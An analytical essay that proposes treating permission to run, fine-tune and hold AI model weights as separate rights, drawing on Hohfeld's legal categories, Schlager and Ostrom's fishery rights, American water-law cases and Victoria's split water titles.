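# Separate rights to run, fine-tune and hold an AI model, on the pattern of water rights

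## Property as a bundle of rights, and the ways a model is made available

A hospital that adopts an AI model may want to use it in several ways. Its doctors may want to run the model, for instance to summarise a long patient file. Its data team may want to adapt the model by training it further on the hospital's own records. The hospital may also want to keep a copy on its own machines, so that no patient data leaves the building. The company that built the model might willingly let the hospital run it but refuse to hand over a copy, and a regulator might permit a different combination of these uses.

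Lawyers in common-law countries often describe ownership as a bundle of rights over one thing, and different people can hold different rights at the same time. Water law can treat taking water from a river, using it up and using it in place separately, and some countries issue separate titles for them. Access to an AI model might divide similarly into permissions to run it, fine-tune it and hold it, each of which a grantor could give, police and take back on its own. No published work appears to develop this comparison in full, so much of it has to rest on inference.

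Hospitals already face the choice. Alyx Arnett reported in the trade magazine *24x7* that early adopters built their own internal chatbots and that vendors have since begun to sell versions made for healthcare. *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model* (2026), a survey by researchers in Magdeburg, reports that 44% of users at a German university hospital, which runs a language model on its own premises, said it saved them at least half an hour of work a week. Griot and colleagues, in *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records*, describe an assistant that works inside a hospital's record system and stays within the hospital's secure network to protect patient privacy. Both hospitals needed a working copy of a model and permission to use it, but not full ownership.

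### Ownership in pieces

A rented house is a simple example of property as a bundle of rights. The tenant lives in the house, and the landlord collects the rent and can sell the building. A neighbour may have a right of way across the garden, and the bank that lent the purchase money can force a sale if the landlord stops paying. If the tenancy ends, the neighbour's and the bank's rights stay the same. Anyone who hopes to divide access to a model would want the separate rights to be independent in the same way.

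The analysis behind the "bundle of rights" goes back to the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld, although he never used that phrase. In *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, Hohfeld (1913) criticised lawyers for using "property" to mean sometimes a physical object and sometimes the legal relations people have concerning it. He preferred the second meaning. In that sense, a landowner and a neighbour with a right of way both hold legal relations concerning the land, and the landowner holds many more of them.

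Hohfeld then sorted the relations into four pairs, each describing one situation from two people's sides. If a landowner has a *right* (Hohfeld thought "claim" the better word) that a stranger stay off the land, the stranger has a *duty* to stay off. The landowner also has a *privilege* to walk on the land, which means only that the landowner has no duty to keep away, and the stranger has a *no-right* to object. A *power* is the ability to change legal relations by one's own act, as when the landowner sells, and anyone whose legal relations can be changed this way has a *liability*. An ordinary stranger cannot sell the landowner's land, so the stranger has a *disability* and the landowner has an *immunity*, though a sheriff with a court's writ may have the power that the stranger lacks.

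Hohfeld illustrates the distinction between a claim and a privilege with a shrimp salad. Suppose the owners of the salad tell a guest to eat it if he can, but do not promise to leave him alone. The guest then has a privilege of eating the salad but no claim that they let him eat it, so he wrongs nobody by eating, and an owner who holds on to the dish wrongs nobody either.

Hohfeld's examples involved land and salad, but his distinctions apply fairly easily to software. Like the guest, a hospital with bare permission to run a model does nothing wrong by running it, and the provider does nothing wrong by switching the service off. If the contract promises a year of service, the hospital also has a claim. If the provider may cancel on notice, the provider has a power and the hospital a liability. If the provider has given up the ability to cancel, the hospital has an immunity. The phrase "the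 right to use the model" is suspect because people would ordinarily use it for all of these arrangements.

Hohfeld's scheme describes the form of a legal relation but doesn't specify what an owner typically has. Tony Honoré, who held Oxford's chair of civil law from 1971 to 1988 (*Editorial introduction to ‘Ownership’ by A. M. Honoré (1961)*, 2012), did so in his essay "Ownership". It lists eleven "incidents", or standard features, of ownership: the rights to possess, to use, to manage, to the income and to the capital; the right to security against having the thing taken away; the ability to pass it on to successors; the absence of a fixed end date; a duty to prevent harmful use; exposure to seizure for debt; and what Honoré called residuary character. Honoré thought a person could be an owner without having all eleven. A landlord, for example, remains the owner while a tenant has possession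 and use.

Residuary character means that when a lesser right in a thing ends, whatever that right covered returns to the owner. When a tenancy expires, for example, the owner gets back an empty house. A licence over a downloaded file can expire just as completely in law, but the owner gets nothing back unless the holder deletes the file.

The version of the bundle most useful for comparison with rivers comes from the study of shared natural resources. In 1992 Schlager and Ostrom, in *Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources*, distinguished five rights, with fisheries as their main example:

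- *Access* is the right to enter a defined physical property.
- *Withdrawal* is the right to take the products of the resource, such as fish or water. (It has nothing to do with withdrawing a permission.)
- *Management* is the right to regulate how people use the resource and to transform it by making improvements.
- *Exclusion* is the right to decide who may have access, and how they may transfer it.
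- *Alienation* is the right to sell or lease management, exclusion or both.

Schlager and Ostrom call access and withdrawal operational rights, because their holders act under rules. They call management, exclusion and alienation collective-choice rights, because their holders help make the rules for others. "Authorised users" have only access and withdrawal. "Claimants" also have management, like the net fishers of Jambudwip, an island in the Bay of Bengal, who agreed among themselves where each crew could set its net but could not keep newcomers out. "Proprietors" can also exclude others, like the cod fishers of Newfoundland, who allotted fishing berths by a lottery open only to their own community but could not sell their right to run the system. An "owner" has all these rights and can also sell the right to run such a system.

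Schlager and Ostrom describe the five rights as independent of one another, with the qualification, important for AI, that some rights require others. A right to take fish is useless to someone who may not enter the fishing ground, and nobody can sell a right they do not have. A grantor can therefore often grant the lower rights and withhold the higher ones, but cannot always grant a higher right without a lower one. The five rights fit AI models only loosely. Fine-tuning somewhat resembles management because it transforms the resource, but fishers who alter a lagoon alter it for everybody, whereas a hospital that fine-tunes its own version of a model leaves the original unchanged.

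Some property theorists reject the bundle view because they think it reduces ownership to a loose list of rights and gives too little attention to the thing owned.

### What there is to divide

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a general-purpose AI model as a neural network, a web of simple processing units arranged in layers. The strengths of the connections between units are the model's **weights**. Training adjusts the weights over billions or trillions of examples until the network produces useful outputs. The first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The trained weights are a set of numbers, which anyone who has them can copy like any other file.

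**Inference** is the use of a trained model to compute an output from an input, such as a summary of a patient's history that a doctor has asked for. It ordinarily leaves the model's weights unchanged. **Fine-tuning** is further training on additional data, which adapts the model to a task by changing its weights or adding new ones. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a general-purpose model that developers train further on a large collection of radiological images.

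A model also differs from the product built around it. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat interface, content filters and web access. A provider can therefore add controls to the product that are not part of the weights, and a person who obtains only the weights does not get those controls.

### From a chat window to a download

Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels of access to a model, adapted from earlier work by Rishi Bommasani. These levels are finer than the common division into open and closed models. The table below lists them and adds an inference, based on their descriptions, about how far each level would meet the hospital's three wishes.

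| Level of access | What users can do | Run? | Fine-tune? | Hold the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | No | No | No |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one application, such as a chatbot | Yes | No | No |
| API access to the model | Send requests from their own software | Yes | No | No |
| API access to fine-tuning | Adapt the model through the provider's service | Yes | Yes | No |
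| Open-weight | Download the weights and run them on their own computers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions | Download all of these under a licence that limits use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fully open | Download, modify and share all of these without restriction on use | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An API (application programming interface) lets one program send requests to another. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the levels with examples from 2025: the image generator Midjourney v7 for hosted access, Anthropic's Claude 4 for requests through an API, OpenAI's GPT-5 for fine-tuning through an API, and Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 for downloadable weights. Newer models have come out since, but the levels still describe the main options.

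The upper rows are some evidence that the permissions can be separated. Companies already sell inference without fine-tuning, and they sell fine-tuning without handing over the weights. They have reasons to withhold both. Fine-tuning can undo a developer's safety training, as Bengio and colleagues note. The weights attract thieves because they are so expensive to produce, and each additional holder gives thieves another place to steal them from.

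The weights are released only at the last three levels. These levels differ in what else comes with the weights and in what the licence forbids, but at all three the holder can in practice run and alter the model, so no level offers possession without the ability to run it. Schlager and Ostrom found this kind of dependence among fishing rights, but here the order is partly reversed, because permission to hold an ordinary downloadable model brings the ability to run and alter it.

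Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight* model, but a licence can still restrict their use. Bengio and colleagues distinguish such models from open-source software, which usually comes with permissive terms. Meta's Llama models, for example, are open-weight but have restrictive licence conditions. A user who breaks those conditions may lose the privilege, in Hohfeld's sense, of using the model, yet keep a working copy. Hohfeld warned against confusing a legal power with the physical power to do something. Here, the developer may keep the legal power to end a permission, but it cannot recall the weights once they are public. Hosting sites can take down their copies, which deters casual users but does little about copies that people have already stored elsewhere.

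*Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026), a law review article titled *Unbundling AI Openness* in a 2025 draft, is the closest published work to this approach. It criticizes the choice between open and closed as a habit inherited from open-source software. It divides AI into components, including computing hardware, data, source code, weights, system prompts (standing instructions to a model) and the people who build it, and argues that each can be more or less open, with different benefits and drawbacks. This divides AI by what a developer opens up. The hospital's problem also requires dividing a single component, the weights, by what someone may do with them, and the bundle of rights is more useful for that than a list of parts.

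### Two kinds of licence

The word "licence" covers two arrangements. A *private licence* is a permission that the company controlling a model gives to a customer or to the public. A *public deployment licence* would be the state's authorisation to make a model available, subject to conditions. Hohfeld thought that a licence is, strictly, the set of facts that creates a privilege, so that an act which would otherwise be a wrong becomes permissible. Both arrangements fit that description, but a private licence lifts a prohibition that rests on the company's own contracts and property rights, while a public deployment licence would lift one that the law has imposed on everybody.

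A contract creates duties between particular people. If the owner of Hohfeld's salad promises one acquaintance never to eat it, the owner has a duty to that acquaintance and to nobody else. Similarly, a hospital's promise not to share a model binds the hospital, but the promise alone does not bind a stranger who ends up with a copy, though copyright or trade-secret law might. The provider can also waive the hospital's promise whenever it likes, but it cannot waive a condition in a public licence. A hospital might need both the company's agreement to supply the model and the state's permission for the company to supply it.

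Schlager and Ostrom describe a public scheme of this kind in Alaska's salmon and herring fisheries. Under a system the state legislature adopted in 1973, an Entry Commission decides how many permits each fishery can have, and it can issue more or buy some back as conditions change. Fishers may transfer their permits freely but may not use them as collateral for loans. They are authorised users, meaning that they have no direct part in writing the rules that define their rights. A boat without a permit has to come back to the same water to fish, so permits stay connected to shares of the fish and the commission can adjust the total.

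Public licensing of AI can be hard to reconcile with the open release of models. Nobel and colleagues cite California's S.B. 1047, a bill vetoed in 2024, which in their reading would have required safety certifications that developers of open-weight frontier models could not give. A developer that has published its weights cannot enforce safeguards on other people's copies or patch them afterwards. They object that such licensing schemes would in practice forbid the open release of some models, and they want policymakers to have finer options. Separate permissions to run, fine-tune and hold a model would be one option, provided that the permissions stay separate once someone has them.

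Whether they do depends on two things. The first is whether the permissions can be separated in practice, so that a grantor who catches a hospital fine-tuning without permission can stop the fine-tuning while the doctors go on using the model. The second is whether the ease of copying undoes the separation. A farmer downstream loses the water that another farmer uses up, and so has every reason to notice. If a hospital makes an extra copy of a model, the provider may never find out, because its own file is unchanged.

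## Diversion, consumption and instream use in water law

The water that drains off one farm often supplies the next, so water law has to regulate what people do with a river as well as who owns the land beside it. The United States has two main systems for this. Settlers brought the *riparian* system from England, and the wetter eastern states still use it. Under it, everyone who owns land along a stream, and no one else, may make reasonable use of its water. Owners keep this right even if they don't use it.

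The riparian system did not suit miners in California, who needed water far from any stream. They developed a custom that let people carry water to distant land as long as they put it to a useful purpose. Western states then made the custom law as *prior appropriation*, according to the Montana Supreme Court in *In Re the Adjudication of the Existing Rights* (2002). Appropriating water means acquiring a right to a certain amount of it by putting it to use. The holder owns this right but not the water, which still belongs to the public.

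When a river runs low, "senior" users, who have the oldest rights, get their full amounts before "junior" users get anything, as Smith (2019) explains in *Instream Flow Rights within the Prior Appropriation Doctrine*. Rights holders can lose a right by not using it, and they can sell it to someone who will use the water elsewhere. The difference between taking water and using it up matters most when they sell.

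### What a water right specifies

The Colorado Supreme Court's *Santa Fe Trail Ranches v. Simpson* (1999) concerned two typical water rights, both once owned by the steelmaker Colorado Fuel and Iron Company. Their *source* is the Purgatoire River in southern Colorado. The older right has a *priority date* of 1 November 1861 and allows the holder to take 0.25 cubic feet of water per second for manufacturing. The other dates from 31 December 1879 and allows 0.5 cubic feet per second for domestic use and manufacturing. Besides a maximum *rate* and a *purpose*, each right has a *point of diversion*, where the water leaves the river, and a *place of use*. Many rights also have a *time of use*, such as the irrigation season. In Colorado, a water court confirms these terms in a decree.

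Lawyers and engineers measure water volume in acre-feet. An acre-foot, about 326,000 gallons, covers an acre to a depth of one foot. A flow of 0.25 cubic feet per second running all year would come to about 181 acre-feet, but the holder of a right to that flow may be entitled to much less, because the decree sets a maximum and the holder may take only what the purpose of the right requires.

### A farm that takes 100 acre-feet and uses up 60

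Suppose a farm diverts a river's entire flow over a dry summer, 100 acre-feet. Its crops use up 60, which is the farm's *consumptive use*. The other 40 run off the fields or seep through the soil back to the river as *return flow*. A downstream neighbour with a junior right depends entirely on those 40 acre-feet.

A city in another valley now wants to buy the farm's right and pipe the water there, so none of it would come back. The table shows what happens to the neighbour if the city takes the full 100 acre-feet and if it takes only 60.

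| | Taken from the river | Returned to the river | Available to the neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The farm irrigates | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| The city takes 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| The city takes 60 | 60 | 0 | 40 |

If the city takes 100, the neighbour loses everything, even though the city has diverted no more than the farm did. If the city takes 60, the remaining 40 stay in the river and the neighbour is no worse off. Under the *no-injury rule*, a change to a water right must not harm other right holders, so the city may move only 60.

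The rule protects junior users as well as senior ones, even though the system ranks users by date. The farm outranks the neighbour as long as it irrigates the way it always has. But the farm's return flow was already part of the river when the neighbour started using it, and Colorado's courts hold that junior users are entitled to the stream conditions that existed when they made their own appropriations.

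*Beneficial use* is a different limit on the right. Colorado's statute defines it as the amount of water that is reasonable for a lawful purpose, using reasonably efficient methods and without waste. This amount can be larger than consumptive use. If the farmer has to divert 100 acre-feet to get 60 to the crops, there is a good case that all 100 are in beneficial use. If the farmer leaves the gate open and diverts 130, the extra 30 are waste and add nothing to the right.

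Many farmers have believed that they should divert as much water as they can to protect a right, an idea popularly known as "use it or lose it". *How Diversion and Beneficial Use of Water Affect the Value and Measure* (Waskom, Rein and colleagues, 2016) sets out to correct this. Crops can use only so much water, so diverting more does not raise consumption, and officials may stop it as wasteful. A farmer also cannot profit by saving water that would have flowed back to the stream. If new sprinklers let the farm divert 75 acre-feet instead of 100 and still consume 60, it can sell 60, as before. The 25 it no longer takes are available to the next user in line.

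The timing and place of the return flow also matter. Water that seeps through a field may reach the river weeks after the farmer applied it, perhaps just when the neighbour needs it. Waskom and colleagues explain that Colorado may let a buyer keep diverting the historical amount if the buyer maintains the old return flows in amount, place and time. A city could in principle take the farm's 100 acre-feet if it returned 40 where and when the farm used to.

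*Green v. Chaffee Ditch Company*, a 1962 Colorado case, shows how a court can calculate how much water a new user may divert. A dissent in the Wyoming Supreme Court's *Basin Electric Power Cooperative v. State Board of Control* (1978) describes the case. The city of Fort Collins wanted to take over an irrigation right. The land needed 360 acre-feet a season, of which the crops consumed 90. Another 5 were lost to evaporation and seepage on the way to the farm, bringing total consumption to 95. Fort Collins returned about half of the water it took, mostly through its sewers, so the court let it divert 190 acre-feet a season, which would keep consumption at 95.

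### Irrigation that nobody had authorised

These calculations need a record of what the old user consumed, and in *Santa Fe Trail Ranches* there was none. The steel company had used its two rights at El Moro, a camp where it baked coal into coke for its furnaces. The local water commissioner estimated that it may have stopped using them 30 or 40 years before 1966, when it leased them to a ditch company for $50 a year. The ditch company took the water from the other side of the river and irrigated fields with it. The decrees did not allow irrigation, and nobody asked a court to change them.

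The irrigation continued until 1997. By then a property owners' association had an option to buy both rights. It needed water for a subdivision of 459 lots. Pumping from the subdivision's three wells would reduce the river's flow, and the association planned to use the old rights to offset the loss. The purchase depended on a court recognising at least 30 acre-feet a year of transferable consumption.

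The steel company's records had disappeared, so the association could not show how much water the coke works had consumed. It relied on the irrigation instead, and claimed 41.4 acre-feet a year for the 1861 right and 12.6 for the other. A right with a lower rate can yield more water than one with a higher rate if it has higher priority, which presumably explains why the 1861 right had the larger claim despite its lower rate. It ranked second in its district's order of priority, and the other ranked 122nd.

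The association argued that officials had known about the irrigation and let it continue, and that no other water user had complained. The water commissioner knew about the irrigation because he owned 95 of the 184 acres that the ditch irrigated, and half of the water went to his land. He testified that it had never occurred to him that the rights did not cover irrigation.

The Colorado Supreme Court rejected the whole claim. An owner can transfer only the consumption that came from the permitted purpose at the permitted place, and the irrigation met neither condition. The officials' tolerance made no difference, because Colorado's legislature had, since 1879, assigned courts to decide what rights exist and officials to distribute water accordingly. In Hohfeld's terms, the commissioner had no power to enlarge the right, even by failing to enforce its limits.

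The missing records also made it impossible to apply the no-injury rule. Claims to the river's water already exceeded the supply, and 54 acre-feet a year might have been far more than the coke works ever consumed. If so, the transfer would have taken water from junior users. The association had the burden of showing otherwise and had no evidence.

Although the decision seems harsh after three decades of productive use, it avoided rewarding the ditch company for never going to court, where other users could have objected. Dividing access to an AI model may raise the same problem. If a provider overlooked a customer's unlicensed fine-tuning for years, the customer might argue that the provider had in effect permitted it.

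### A transfer that would have hurt nobody

*Basin Electric* tested whether the consumption limit, which protects people downstream, still applies when there is nobody to protect. A power cooperative had bought three irrigation rights on the Laramie River in Wyoming and wanted to use the water at a new power station. A ridge ran through the ranch land the rights had served. Above the ridge, water that the crops did not consume drained back to the river. Below it, the unconsumed water ran into a closed basin around Long Lake, where most of it evaporated.

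Wyoming's Board of Control, which rules on such changes, let the cooperative transfer the 3,117 acre-feet that the crops had consumed on both sides of the ridge. The cooperative also wanted to transfer the 2,215 acre-feet that had drained into the closed basin, arguing that no other user had ever received that water and so none would miss it. The city would be making the same argument if it asked for the full 100 acre-feet because the farm's 40 had always run into a salt flat.

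The case depended on how to read a 1973 statute. Under it, a transfer may not exceed the amount historically diverted, nor the historical rate of diversion, nor increase historical consumption, nor reduce historical return flow, nor injure other lawful users. The cooperative read the first four conditions as tests for injury. The Wyoming Supreme Court read each "nor" as introducing a separate limit, and held that the consumption limit applies even when nobody is injured. It reasoned that legislators also wanted to keep people from speculating in water they had never put to good use. If the ranches had wasted the surplus, they had never acquired a right to it that they could sell.

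Two dissenting judges accepted the majority's reading of the statute but thought the state could not constitutionally apply it to rights from before 1909. Earlier law had treated those rights as property that owners could transfer freely if they injured nobody. The judges also objected to treating beneficial use and consumption as the same thing, because no irrigator can deliver to a field exactly the water its plants will absorb, and the board had not found that the ranches used more than they needed.

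On that second point the dissent is persuasive, because a farmer who must divert 100 acre-feet to deliver 60 is not wasting the other 40. The majority conceded that beneficial use can exceed consumption in some cases, and it deferred to the board on whether this was one of them. The board had some basis for its view, since it had inspected the land and believed that much of the water in Long Lake came from poor irrigation practice. The board thought the cooperative would get a windfall if it could sell the surplus, while the dissenters thought other users on the Laramie would get one if the cooperative could not sell it.

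States also differ on how far past use should limit a sale. The Wyoming court cites a New Mexico case in which the owner could transfer the whole amount in the decree, regardless of how much anyone had used since. Wyoming's stricter consumption limit has a purpose other than protecting other users' supply. Limits on customers' use of an AI model would also need such a purpose, because one customer's use does not reduce another's supply.

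### One right with two measures

In Colorado and Wyoming, the farm ordinarily owns a single water right. Officials and courts measure it in two ways for different purposes, by the 100 acre-feet the farm may take and by the 60 it may use up.

Officials usually measure diversion because they can read it at the headgate, the gate where water enters a ditch. Even that is difficult in Colorado, where a water commissioner may have hundreds of structures to visit in a season. The reading also doesn't show which fields get the water or how much the crops consume. Recorded rights can far exceed actual use. In 1955, Wyoming had recorded rights to irrigate 417,000 acres directly from the Little Laramie River, but irrigators were watering about 200,000.

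Consumption usually becomes important when an owner wants to change a right, and then someone has to estimate it. In *Basin Electric* the board assumed that each intensively irrigated acre consumed 0.969 acre-feet a year. For 1,921 such acres below the ridge, that came to 1,861 acre-feet. The board counted another 1,015 acres at 60% of that rate because the ranches had irrigated them less, which added 590 acre-feet. In Colorado, according to Waskom and colleagues, consumption is the lesser of the water that reached the crops and the water the crops could have used.

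The farm cannot ordinarily sell the right to divert 100 to one buyer and the right to consume 60 to another. Someone who held only the second right would have permission to use up water but not to take it from the river. Smith describes a model by the economists Ronald Griffin and Shih-Hsun Hsu in which a market that traded the two rights separately would be efficient if someone worked out how much return flow passes between every pair of users. A river with 20 users has 190 pairs, and Smith thinks the cost makes such a market unlikely. Australia and Chile have nevertheless split some of what an American water right combines into separately held titles.

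### Rights to leave water in the river

An *instream right* is a right to have water stay in its channel, for example to keep fish alive. The holder diverts nothing and consumes little or nothing, so this is a different kind of right rather than a portion of an irrigator's 100 or 60. For a long time, Colorado's courts would not recognise it.

The main objection to instream rights was that an appropriation required a diversion. Digging a ditch notified others of a claim and showed its rough size, and the expense discouraged speculators. Without that requirement, Smith points out, the first person to arrive could have claimed an entire stream for free and charged everyone who came later. When a public water district tried to claim a flow for fish, the Colorado Supreme Court held in *Colorado River Water Conservation Dist. v. Rocky Mountain Power Co* (1965) that a right to keep a stream flowing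 was a riparian right and inconsistent with prior appropriation.

In 1973 Colorado's legislature removed diversion from the definition of an appropriation and authorised a state agency, the Colorado Water Conservation Board, to appropriate the minimum flows needed to preserve the natural environment "to a reasonable degree". The board soon applied for rights on the Crystal River and one of its tributaries. It sought 100 cubic feet per second on the lowest stretch from May to September and 60 for the rest of the year.

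Two water districts, including the one that had lost the 1965 case, objected that the state constitution protects a right to "divert" water, so an appropriation without a diversion was unconstitutional. The Colorado Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Colorado River Water Conservation District v. Colorado Water Conservation Board* (1979). It read the word as rejecting the riparian system and guaranteeing that people could carry water to dry land, not as requiring every appropriator to do so. As early as 1883 the court had upheld an appropriation by a man who had built no ditches. It also held that the board's rights outrank later ones, since otherwise newcomers upstream could dry up the river and defeat the purpose of the law.

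An instream right has its own place in the order of priority. Suppose the board acquires one on the stretch just below the farm's headgate. The farm's right is older, so in a dry summer the farm can still take all 100 acre-feet and leave almost no water for the fish. But a new farm upstream would have to let the board's water pass. And if a user with an older right below the stretch wanted to move its diversion above it, the board could object that the move would injure its right, because that water would no longer flow past the fish.

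Smith studied Colorado's records and found that such junior rights achieved more than critics had expected. They deterred new diversions, and anyone who moved an older right upstream had to protect the flow. Existing users also shifted some of their diversions downstream, although their rights were senior to the board's. Smith attributes this to the state's extra measurement and enforcement, which gave other right holders better information about the river. Monitoring is harder for an instream right than for a ditch, because the flow has to last along a whole stretch and one gauge may not be enough. Even so, about forty years after the programme began, the board had created rights on 1,500 stretches totalling 9,005 miles, according to Aspen Journalism's *State of Colorado's instream flow program is lauded, challenged*.

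### Why only one board may hold them

In 1987 Colorado's legislature made the board's authority exclusive, so that nobody else could obtain a right to a minimum flow between two points on a stream. One reason for keeping private claimants out, according to Smith, is that somebody could acquire a junior instream right cheaply and then demand payment from every upstream owner who wanted to change a use. A conservation group can still buy an irrigator's right and donate it to the board, but it then gives up control of the right. Six of the twelve western states that Smith compares let only government bodies hold instream rights.

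The board cannot choose on its own to enforce less than its full water right. The Colorado Supreme Court considered this question in *Aspen Wilderness Workshop, Inc. v. Colorado Water Conservation Board*, which concerned the board's right to 12 cubic feet per second in Snowmass Creek. Mullarkey's dissent quotes the majority's holding that the board must carry out the decree until the water court changes it. The board's decision therefore could not reduce the right, just as official inaction could not enlarge one in *Santa Fe Trail Ranches*.

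Cities found another way to keep water in a river. In 1986 Fort Collins applied for rights to 55 cubic feet per second along a stretch of the Cache la Poudre River that it was developing for recreation, which it called "in-stream rights". After the legislature made the board's authority exclusive, the city withdrew that phrase and based its claim on two dams (*Thornton v. Fort Collins*, Colorado Supreme Court, 1992). One dam returned the river to a channel it had left during floods, and the other had a boat chute and a fish ladder. Thornton, another city with rights to protect, objected that Fort Collins was still claiming a minimum flow.

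The statute defined a diversion to include controlling water within its natural course by means of a structure. The Colorado Supreme Court therefore held that a dam that controls the river for a beneficial use is a diversion, even if the water never leaves the channel and the fish benefit just as they would from a minimum flow. A minimum flow, by contrast, usually involves no structure. The court ruled that the first dam qualified, and added that boat chutes and fish ladders can qualify too because they concentrate the flow. It sent the claim for the second dam back to the water court to decide whether the city would really put the water to use.

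The court said that relabeling a minimum flow did not make it a diversion. But Fort Collins had got close to a right reserved for the state by adding structures and redrafting its claim. According to Covell's *Recreational In-Channel Diversions*, the city later settled with Thornton for 30 cubic feet per second in summer and 5 in winter at the boat chute. Later claims were larger. In 1998 the city of Golden applied for up to 1,000 cubic feet per second for a kayaking course on Clear Creek, which could have been the creek's entire available flow. Upstream users feared that this would let Golden veto all new development there, and Golden settled with them by ranking some of its rights below theirs.

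Colorado now has a category for recreational claims such as kayaking courses, the *recreational in-channel diversion*, which government bodies other than the state board may hold. The word "diversion" is awkward for water that stays in the river, but it distinguishes these rights from the board's minimum flows. Unlike a minimum flow, a kayaking course needs a structure that shapes the current.

### Montana's test

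Montana's courts reached a simpler rule after some confusion. In 1988 the state's supreme court rejected the wildlife department's claim to the water in Bean Lake, a natural lake of about 200 acres that the department stocked with fish. The opinion left unclear whether the claim failed because there was no diversion or because the law had not recognised recreation as a use. By 2000 the state's Water Court had attached a warning based on the case to 1,666 other claims.

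In 2002 the Montana Supreme Court overruled the earlier decision. It held that beneficial use is the test of an appropriation, and that a diversion is necessary only when the use physically requires one, as irrigation does but fishing and watering cattle do not. The claimant must still have intended to appropriate the water and given others notice, but a ditch is only one way to prove this.

The court quoted an argument from the wildlife department's brief in the Bean Lake case. The brief argued that if the department pumped the lake into a neighbouring hollow of the same size and shape and stocked it with the same fish, it would have a diversion and could claim a right. The new lake would cost more and probably be worse for fish, yet it would qualify for a right while the existing lake would not. The court also cited a 1931 Nevada decision about cattle that drank straight from a stream.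 The Nevada judges observed that if drinking is a diversion, and a diversion requires intent, then the intent would have to be that of the cattle.

Rice agreed in *In Re the Adjudication of the Existing Rights* that recreation is a beneficial use but dissented on whether a water right requires a diversion. The ruling concerned rights from before 1973, so the question was what the law had been then. Montana's old statute required claimants to post a notice describing their means and point of diversion, and Rice could find no case from the period that upheld a right without a diversion or some other capture of water. The majority admitted there was none but replied that nobody had litigated the point. Rice has the stronger historical argument, but the majority better explains the purpose of the diversion requirement, because people can give notice of a claim and define its size without digging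 a ditch.

Montana's approach makes an instream right easier to acquire, but the right is still separate from any irrigator's, with its own date, amount and purpose. If the farm in the example abandoned its right, its permissions to take 100 acre-feet and to use up 60 would end together, but a right to keep water in the river for fish would remain.

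## Water rights split into separately held titles

A Colorado water right is a single title, even if officials measure it in several ways. Victoria, in south-eastern Australia, once had a similar arrangement in its irrigation districts, where the entitlement to water came with the land when a farm was sold. On 1 July 2007 the state split these entitlements into three titles in the north, and it did the same in the south a year later. Land Victoria's *Customer Information Bulletin* (2007) described the change as separating water from land.

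### Three titles from one

The state's water department, DEECA, distinguishes the three titles by what each gives its holder:

- A *water share* is a permanent claim to part of the water available in a river system with dams.
- A *delivery share* is a claim to part of the capacity of the channel or pipe that brings water to a farm.
- A *water-use licence* is permission to irrigate a particular piece of land, under conditions such as a maximum volume per season.

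The amount of water a share provides varies by season. Each season the river's managers announce what percentage of every share they can supply, and the resulting volume is the holder's *allocation*. If they announce 60%, the owner of a 100-megalitre share gets 60 megalitres. (A megalitre is a million litres, or about 0.8 acre-feet.) The holder can use the allocation, sell it or keep some in the dam for the following year. Irrigators can therefore trade the permanent share separately from one year's water.

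In Hohfeld's terms, the water-use licence is close to a bare privilege, because nobody owes its holder any water. The water share includes a claim, but only to a part of whatever water is available.

Victoria made this split only on rivers where dams store water for later release. On its other rivers, and for groundwater, farmers still hold a single licence to take and use water.

### An irrigator who sells the water share

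Suppose an irrigator in northern Victoria has a water share of 100 megalitres, a delivery share of one megalitre a day and a licence to irrigate the farm. An almond grower in another district offers to buy the water share.

The irrigator first applies to the local water corporation, which runs the channels. If the corporation approves the sale, it issues a transfer form, and the parties have two months to record the transfer in a public register before the approval lapses. Until they record it, new allocations keep going to the irrigator. A bank may hold a mortgage over the water share alone, in which case the bank must also consent to the sale.

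Once the registrar records the sale, the grower receives all future allocations. The delivery share stays with the farm because, according to the Victorian Water Register, it belongs to the land, and it would pass to anyone who bought the farm. The water-use licence still covers the same fields. The irrigator no longer has a permanent claim to water but can still receive and use it, and so can go on farming by buying allocations from other people each year.

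Goulburn-Murray Water's *Delivery Shares* (2020), a fact sheet from the corporation that supplies much of the region, states that owners of delivery shares pay an annual infrastructure fee whether or not any water reaches them. Somebody who buys a farm with a delivery share but no water share has to pay it too. In return, the delivery share gives the farm a claim on the channel's capacity. When customers order more water than the channel can carry, the corporation rations deliveries according to each property's daily rate. An irrigator with a delivery share of one megalitre a day can receive 270 megalitres over a 270-day season before paying a higher charge for casual use.

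The irrigator can give up the delivery share separately, either by transferring it to another property in the same district or by terminating it. Termination generally costs ten times the annual fee, so an irrigator who paid A$3,000 a year would owe A$30,000. The corporation would then no longer have to maintain a service to the farm. An irrigator who had kept a water share would still hold it and could sell its allocations.

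There is a good reason to charge a termination fee, though this one seems steep. A channel costs about the same to maintain whether it serves 50 farms or 30, so each farm that leaves adds to the costs of those that remain. When water and land were held under a single title, an owner could not easily sell the water and abandon the channel. Once Victoria separated them, it had to set the amount a departing irrigator owes the neighbours.

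The three titles are owned separately but used together. To water a crop, an irrigator on a channel needs an allocation, a way to receive it and permission to apply it to the land. Someone who holds only a water share can trade it but cannot irrigate with it.

### What Australia's experience shows

Michael Young of the University of Adelaide, a prominent advocate of Australia's separate titles, argued in *Unbundling Water Rights* (2015) that American states should adopt a similar system. He cited its performance in the long "millennium" drought of the 2000s, when irrigators' allocations fell by two-thirds but the gross value of irrigated production fell by less than 20%.

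This comparison is good evidence that Australian farming adapted to scarcity. It is weaker evidence that trade helped, since farmers can also respond to a drought by changing crops or improving their equipment, and crop prices affect the value of what they grow. It is weaker still as evidence that splitting the titles helped. According to DEECA, official trade in Victoria began in 1987 for temporary transfers and in 1991–92 for permanent ones, before the state created separate titles in 2007.

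Young also credits the reforms with adding about $200 million to Australia's economy in 2008–09. The figure comes from an economic model commissioned by the country's National Water Commission. It is an estimate of the effect of water trading and does not isolate the effect of unbundling.

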